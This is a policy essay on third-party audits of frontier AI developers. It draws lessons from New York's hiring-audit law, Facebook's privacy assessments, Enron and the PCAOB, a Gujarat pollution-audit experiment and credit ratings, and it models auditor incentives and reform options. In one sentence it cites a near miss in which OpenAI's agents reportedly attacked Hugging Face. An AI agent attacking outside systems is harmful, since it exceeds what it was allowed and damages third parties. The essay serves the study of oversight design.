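The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not require any particular result.

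*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

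The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Auditors had said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad ratio had good reason to withhold it, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day.

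In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, covering the period up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unfavorable results. But the quality of the audits was poor. Some auditors used invented applicants, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. About 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some real applicants. If all the applicants with missing data in each audit had belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

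Auditors did not calculate the ratio consistently. The law requires them to compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

The city's enforcement agency did little to correct this. It reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

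Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective audit system, partly because it left key terms unclear. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city also left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

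Frontier developers will find it harder to claim that they are exempt, because the Illinois law covers them based on computing power and revenue and requires the large ones to register. But like New York's law, it sets no pass mark, and what its auditors must assess is much harder to measure. New York's auditors disagreed about how to calculate a ratio of two percentages. Auditors in Illinois may have to interpret a company's promise to limit help with biological weapons.

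### Facebook and the large platforms

Facebook's privacy assessments more closely resemble the circular audit. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

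PwC examined Facebook management's claim that the company's privacy controls worked, using company-specific criteria that management had set out. In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were operating effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users through a quiz app. The public later learned that as many as 87 million people might have been affected.

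PwC may have done what its contract required. An assessor can confirm that a company operates its listed controls even if the list omits the important danger, in this case what outside apps did with the data they collected. The FTC seems to have drawn a similar lesson. When it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also required future assessors to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and gave itself the power to approve and remove assessors. PwC's assessment did not alert the FTC to the largest privacy scandal in Facebook's history, though one failure does not show that every such assessment is useless.

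The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a similar method to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. Illinois requires less, though Cooley sees its audit as part of the same trend.

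Some of the Digital Services Act's duties are specific enough for an auditor to check directly, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. Others are vague, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks like harm to elections or to children's wellbeing. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) surveys audit requirements, including the Act's, and concludes that what it means to audit an AI often remains vague. The European Commission's rules for these audits require each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor may choose better benchmarks, but the platform's are the easiest place to start.

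The first reports appeared in late 2024. A positive opinion on the advertising archive is fairly informative, but a positive opinion on "effective" protection of children depends on how the auditor and the platform interpreted "effective".

### Standards that grow out of practice

Defenders of early audits reply that nobody can write good standards for work that hardly anyone has done. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance alongside longer-term standards. Singer and colleagues describe a related dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. They defend California's law partly because it generates evidence for better rules later. Financial auditors also worked long before anyone wrote down most of their standards.

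New York's audits were disappointing but still instructive. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) used published audits to build compliance software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes the problems they found with the law's data requirements and metrics, which other cities could avoid. Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future audit laws, including a central public collection of reports in a standard format.

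But people can learn from early audits only if they can read and compare them. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding New York's reports, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Illinois auditors must describe their methods, which should help, but developers may redact the details that other auditors most need. The state could reduce this problem by letting auditors compare unredacted methods in private.

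Someone also has to turn the lessons into requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. The Illinois emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, starting in January 2029, a year after the first audits become due. Without such a duty, each auditor may improve its own methods while the weakest developers keep choosing the weakest criteria.

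The hardest condition to meet is that bad audits must come to light. When a company collapses soon after a clean financial audit, people ask what the auditor missed. Inadequate biological safeguards may go unnoticed for years. Near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, can provide some of the missing evidence. Governments could also test auditors directly, for instance by having a developer secretly weaken a filter on a test system and seeing whether the auditor notices.

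## Financial auditing: what it took to make audits reliable

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for auditing frontier developers. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every set of accounts they approve. But reputation was only part of what made financial audits reliable. American lawmakers and accountants built the present system over about 70 years, usually strengthening it after a fraud.

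### Compulsory audits and private standards

Many American companies paid for audits before any law required them. The economist George Benston reported that accountants audited 82% of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926. But each company largely decided how much its auditor would examine. After the crash of 1929, Congress made audits compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could demand audited accounts from listed companies every year.

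Congress could have given this work to government auditors. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued for private ones at a 1933 Senate hearing. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants.

Detailed standards came later. For years Price Waterhouse approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, without visiting its warehouses, because customary practice did not require it. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. The next year the accountants' professional body told its members to watch clients count their stock and to ask the clients' customers to confirm what they owed. The body adopted general auditing standards in 1948. Private committees also wrote the accounting rules, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, has done so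 since 1973. The SEC has the legal power to write these rules itself but mostly leaves them to the board.

From 1977, each large accounting firm also paid a rival to review its quality controls every three years. Around the start of 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review that had not covered the Enron audit.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

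Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used partnerships to report profits it had not made and to hide its debts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships, so he had an interest on both sides of their deals with Enron. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could keep such an entity's debts off its own books if, among other things, outsiders had put up at least 3% of the entity's capital. Enron designed entities to pass this test, but some failed it.

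Andersen saw much of this. While auditing Enron's 1997 accounts, it proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen dropped them as immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client because of its aggressive accounting and Fastow's conflict of interest. They noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

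Andersen's accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods, but the firm let the partner in charge of each audit make the final decision. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit overseer, blames this arrangement for the failure. Logothetis said the experts told the Enron partner exactly what the accounting should be and he ignored them (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*).

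In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who fell out with Enron's managers would have put both sums at risk. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous few years by $586 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, a firm that had employed 85,000 people, had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

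The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but that threat did not make Andersen careful. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million SEC penalty over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Most of Andersen's other clients stayed, leaving in large numbers only after Enron collapsed and Andersen itself faced prosecution.

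### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting to billions of dollars in false profits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously that month, according to a PCAOB statement.

The act ended the large firms' self-policing and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's control. Every firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects. The compulsory fees total $306 million for 2026 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026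 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

Other parts of the act changed how auditors, managers and directors deal with one another.

| Subject | Requirement | Problem at Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, internal auditing, financial software design or several other services | Large fees besides the audit; Andersen checking its own work |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the client after five years | Partners who had grown close to the client |
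| Audit committee | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers who could punish a critical auditor |
| Certification | The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally vouch for the accounts and controls, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate | Executives who said they had not known |
| Internal controls | Managers assess the company's controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on them | Safeguards that existed on paper but did not stop Fastow |

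Internal controls are routines that prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The nearest equivalent at a frontier developer might be a rule that no engineer can loosen a biological weapons filter alone.

### Whether audits became better

PCAOB inspectors report how often they find a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The table's figures come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and, for earlier years, from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

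| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US firms | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All inspected firms | | | | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Smaller US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | | | | | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | | | | | 76% | 58% |

These figures do not represent all audits, because inspectors choose most of their sample based on risk (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Still, two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors were finding fault with about a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. Progress has been uneven elsewhere too, with regulators around the world finding a problem in 47% of the audits they inspected in 2014, 26% in 2022 and 35% in 2025 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global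 uptick in audit inspection problems*).

In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the latest improvement in American audit inspection results. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and he puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four had continued their recent trend, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but he admits this is speculation because the process is secret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Both explanations could be partly true, and the figures are not enough to distinguish them, because a deficiency rate falls both when auditors improve and when inspectors become more lenient.

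Several studies avoid this problem by measuring something other than the inspectors' own verdicts. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. PCAOB inspectors could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments, including China's at the time, kept them out. The two groups had done work of similar quality before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used differences in when American auditors were first inspected. Once a company's auditor had come under the new regime, investors reacted more strongly to surprises in the company's earnings, presumably because they trusted the numbers more.

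Together these studies are fairly good evidence that inspecting auditors improves audits, but they do not show that audits catch most frauds. When Andersen collapsed, its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed hidden frauds. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) used this episode to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally discovered, and that one in ten large listed US companies commits securities fraud in any year.

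Inspections can also make audits look better than they are, because firms prepare for them. Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, told Ho's audience of investor advisers that firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to choose and "send an army of people" to review those files. KPMG obtained confidential lists of coming inspections from people who had worked at the PCAOB, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle that case and a separate one over cheating on training exams. An AI developer that knows which model version or which week an auditor will examine could prepare in the same way.

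### The cost, and the four firms that remain

The opinion on internal controls was the most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley. The SEC had expected the new control rules to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion reported spending $4.4 million each in the first year. Costs later fell, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having an auditor examine their controls. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that a company losing this exemption typically paid its auditor $219,000 (13%) more a year. That increase matters to a small company but would be negligible for a leading frontier developer.

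Market concentration may be the more serious drawback. The United States had eight dominant accounting firms in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and Andersen's collapse left four, which now audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. A large bank that uses one of them for consulting and another for tax advice may have only two left to choose from as its auditor.

The government has also become reluctant to destroy another firm. In 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform from KPMG instead of indicting it for selling illegal tax shelters. Officials could be just as reluctant to revoke an AI auditor's licence.

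### Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. By then Germany had most of the American safeguards, including a public audit overseer and limits on consulting.

One of the most basic tests in auditing is to ask a client's bank directly how much of the client's money it holds. According to the Financial Times, EY did not do this for three years with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. The standard was clear and EY had a right to the information, but it trusted papers that its client could forge. Someone auditing an AI developer would make a similar mistake by reading the developer's own logs without checking them against the running system.

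Government oversight also failed at first. When Financial Times journalists published evidence of fraud, Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. In 2023 the German audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and banks.

### The American overseer in 2026

The PCAOB has lost some of its independence and funding since 2025. The House of Representatives voted that year to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Ho reports that the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The board has asked for $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

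Enforcement has weakened as well. The board completed 28 cases about audits in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Its penalties for the year fell by half to about $17.6 million. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that Williams had been "forced out".

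In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports.

Logothetis has a reasonable case for some changes. He wants inspectors to examine how a whole firm controls quality, then concentrate on the riskiest part of each audit. At Coca-Cola, which he audited, that would be taxes in many countries rather than the stock of drinks. But he and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, the firm with the steepest improvement, and Kramer says neither agency has stated whether the two stayed out of decisions about EY's inspection.

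Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need funding that auditors do not control and some protection from officials who want it to be less strict. Congress gave the PCAOB the funding but not the protection.

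### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

AI auditors still have no equivalent of the accounting rules. Writing such rules for biological safeguards would help, but developers could game them. Enron designed partnerships to meet the 3% test, and a developer with a 20% threshold like Alder's could adjust its trial until the result was 19%.

Financial audits also work because companies make thousands of similar transactions that other parties also record. If 1% of a company's invoices are fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the auditor can ask the supposed customer about it. Someone auditing an AI developer could sample conversations in the same way to check that a filter is running. But an attacker may try hundreds of wordings until one gets through, so a filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests in a random sample may still fail against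 him. Outside confirmation is also harder to get. A cloud company could tell the auditor how much computing power a developer had rented, but there is no cloud company to ask when a developer uses its own data centres.

Investors can sue a careless financial auditor. If a company sells shares using materially false audited accounts, the buyers can sue the auditor, which then has to show that it investigated reasonably. People who buy the shares later usually have to prove that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act gives the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack a comparable claim.

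Andersen failed to stand up to Enron even though it had many other clients, which should make an auditor more willing to risk losing one. Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of the firm's $9.3 billion worldwide revenue, so Andersen could easily have afforded to lose them, but the partner in charge and his Houston office could not. A specialist AI auditor with three developers as clients might lose a third of its income by offending one of them, which would put the whole firm in that partner's position.

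The largest difference between financial and AI audits is how much of the harm can be undone after a mistake. A company can correct its accounts, and courts can return some of the money that investors lost, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recover model weights that thieves have copied. If legislators wait for an AI equivalent of Enron before strengthening audits, that failure could kill many people.

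The comparison therefore supports compliance audits more strongly than adequacy assessments. Auditors have long experience checking whether a control exists and whether staff follow it, and this skill should transfer well to a developer's release procedures or server security. They have much less experience judging how likely a rare disaster is.

Even the part of financial auditing that transfers to AI needs good records. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit by reading the auditor's working papers, which the law requires firms to keep for seven years. An overseer could not judge an Illinois AI auditor's work this way if the developer had forbidden the auditor to take notes. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the proposed FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

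### What the White House accord copies

The six companies' accord with the White House follows the outline of Sarbanes-Oxley. The internal safety teams and technical controls correspond to a company's internal controls, the external auditor to its accounting firm, and the independent board committee to its audit committee.

The companies did not copy the parts that give these arrangements force. The accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect auditors, and it does not ban them from selling consulting to the companies they audit. No executive risks prison for falsely vouching for a safeguard. Sarbanes-Oxley has the audit committee choose the auditor, but under the accord managers may well choose one before the committee first meets, because the hiring deadline comes first.

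### What each side can take from the history

People who want audits to replace prescriptive regulation can point out that most large companies already bought audits before 1933, and that private accountants did the work and wrote most of the standards. The SEC has shown that a government can hold the power to set detailed rules for decades and still leave most of the drafting to experts. Sarbanes-Oxley also does not prescribe how an energy company should trade.

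It does, however, bar auditors from selling certain services and limit how many years a partner can stay on an audit. Much of this is prescriptive regulation in the strict sense, applied to auditors and boards instead of products. The voluntary audits of the 1920s did not prevent the abuses that led to the 1933 act, and the peer reviews that began in 1977 did not prevent Andersen's failures. The best evidence of improvement comes from compulsory inspection by a public body. The history thus favours the supplement thesis, though Congress made audits compulsory only after a stock market crash and required inspections of them only after two huge bankruptcies.

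Legislators working on AI can copy the finished design without repeating those 70 years. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both make audits compulsory, but neither requires independent directors to choose the compliance auditor.

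## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, developers hire and pay their own auditors. Critics expect these auditors to be lenient. How lenient they are should depend on what they would lose by writing an honest report and what they would risk by writing a dishonest one.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's filter for biological weapons questions doesn't work. If the auditor reports this, it loses *F*, the fees that the annoyed developer would otherwise have paid it in future. If it issues a clean report instead, there is a probability *q* that someone will expose the report as false. Exposure would cost the auditor *L* in damages, fines and lost business. An auditor that cares only about money therefore reports honestly if

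*q* × *L* > *F*.

If the developer pays $4 million a year and would have kept the auditor for another five years, the auditor has $20 million in future fees (*F*) at stake. With a 5% chance of exposure, the auditor's loss if exposed (*L*) would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh those fees. A small nonprofit doesn't have that much to lose. Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report anyway, but when *L* is too small to deter them financially, the system depends on their conscience.

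Frontier AI has very few developers, which makes the test harder to pass. If an exposed auditor would lose all *n* of its clients, and each pays the same fee, then *L* is *n* × *F*, and the auditor reports honestly only if *q* is greater than 1/*n*. For an auditor with 100 clients, the chance of exposure must be above 1%, but for one with three clients it must be above 33%. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. A larger firm is safer only if the person signing the report cares about the whole firm, and Arthur Andersen's partner on the Enron audit apparently didn't.

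Catastrophes are also rare, which keeps *q* low. If only a disaster would expose the report, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000, *L* would have to exceed $20 billion. Even after a disaster, investigators might not be able to prove that the filter was already broken when the auditor examined it.

Auditors can also depend on developers for access and future jobs. METR accepts no payment from developers for its reviews, but it would have little to review if they stopped giving it access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is evaluating. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check would miss this offer, as well as recent employment and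 past consulting, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to put pressure on an evaluator. He is openly hostile to the Forum, but his objections are specific enough for it to address or rebut.

Evaluators might also have reasons to be too harsh. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry about AI catastrophes, and an evaluator whose donors expect danger might fear disappointing them by finding none.

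### An experiment with polluting factories

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to be audited every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

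For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board to test whether different incentives would make the auditors honest. They studied all 473 factories subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and kept the rest under the old one.

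Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and nearly twice the 24,000 that factories under the old system reported paying. Engineering colleges, which could not audit these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

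Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges checked a sample of factories under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit makes a factory appear to comply without being low enough to raise suspicion.

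Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest firms. Some cheating continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of factories as just below the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

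The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

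The pollution board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the heaviest polluters risked the most from an honest audit. When the board's inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work, or share the money with the factory. Factories would still look for lenient auditors if assignment were not random, even with repeat measurements.

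The condition *q* × *L* > *F* helps explain why modest penalties worked. Random assignment removed most of *F*, because a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news, and the repeat measurements raised *q*. Pay for the best and worst auditors differed by only 17,500 rupees (about $350), although auditors may also have feared being dropped from the scheme.

### What Gujarat can teach about frontier AI

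These results carry over best to compliance audits. A second team can go back over the same 1,000 conversations and check whether a filter ran, just as a college can remeasure a chimney. An adequacy assessment is harder to check this way. If two assessors disagree about the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, both may be honest, and paying them to agree would only encourage them to copy each other.

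Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working at these factories in the first year, while only a few organisations can assess frontier models. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. Auditors of a company like Anthropic or Google would surely need longer assignments too.

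To improve safeguards, a truthful report also has to lead to a penalty that the company fears. The fines in Illinois are a much milder penalty than cutting off a developer's electricity, so more honest auditors there might improve reports without improving safeguards much.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. A frontier developer could offer a checker far more than a textile plant could. The researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. In every audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor.

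### Borrowers who pay for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, work in a market much closer to the one for AI auditors, with a few large firms and sophisticated clients. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged borrowers, and rose to match after S&P began charging them too. They rose mainly for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or were of lower quality.

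Duflo and colleagues summarise two more studies with similar findings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia (2011) compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of bundled debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

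None of these studies is a randomised experiment, but together they suggest that leniency grows with *F*, even in firms with reputations to protect. This matters for frontier AI because defenders of developer-paid audits often rely on reputation to keep auditors strict. Reputation should also work better for rating agencies than for AI auditors, because enough borrowers default each year for investors to see whose ratings were wrong.

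Reformers have struggled to change who chooses the rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, so a borrower could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to certain securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

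### Seven ways to change the incentives

The proposals for AI auditors address different parts of the condition. The table compares them with the two main American measures of 2026, a state law and a bill in Congress.

| Design | Effect on the condition | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties and result-based fees | Lowers *F*, but not the value of future contracts | Yes | Yes for compliance auditors; officials would write the conflict rules for licensed verifiers (IVOs) |
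| Pooled funding | Lowers *F* if the developer cannot choose the auditor | No | No |
| Assignment by a public body | Removes most of *F* | No | No |
| Rotation | Limits *F* to a few years of fees | No | No |
| Re-audit of a sample | Raises *q* | No | Officials may order repeat assessments, but no regular sample |
| Liability of auditors | Raises *L*, up to what the auditor can pay | No special rule | IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct |
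| Payment by insurers | Raises *L* for harms the policy covers | No | No |

The Illinois bans stop a developer from owning part of its auditor or offering a bonus for a clean report. They don't cover the $20 million in the example, because that money consists of ordinary fees for future years, which the developer can withdraw by not renewing the contract.

Pooled funding alone has a similar weakness. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays every auditor, but a developer that chose its own auditor could still replace that auditor. The fund helps most when auditors are assigned to developers. It would also help nonprofits carry out assessments without asking developers or wealthy donors for money.

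Assignment does the most to reduce *F*, but it gives the assigning body a lot of power. An administration could send a lenient auditor to a developer it favored or a hostile one to a developer it disliked. Drawing at random from a list of qualified auditors would limit that power. The list might contain only three names, but a public body could assign a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists in subjects such as biosecurity. The FRONTIER Act already allows an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole.

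Rotation limits how many years of fees an auditor can lose. With a three-year limit, an auditor writing its first report has only two more years of fees to lose, so *F* falls from $20 million to $8 million and the necessary *L* from $400 million to $160 million. In its last year the auditor has no renewal to lose, but it may hope for work from another developer, or from the same one later, and a reputation for leniency could help with both. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though the state already had a three-year limit.

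Re-auditing a sample looks especially promising because it can expose a false report without a disaster. With only about six developers, an overseer would do better to repeat a fifth of the checks in every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits. An auditor who falsified three checks would then face about a 49% chance that the overseer repeated at least one of them. If repeating a falsified check always exposed it, *L* would only have to exceed about $41 million. The overseer would need its own access to the developer's systems, and the developer would have to preserve them as they were during the audit.

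CSIS has proposed a national AI incident database, modelled on one for aviation, mainly so that insurers can estimate losses. Reports of near misses could also reveal weaknesses that audits missed.

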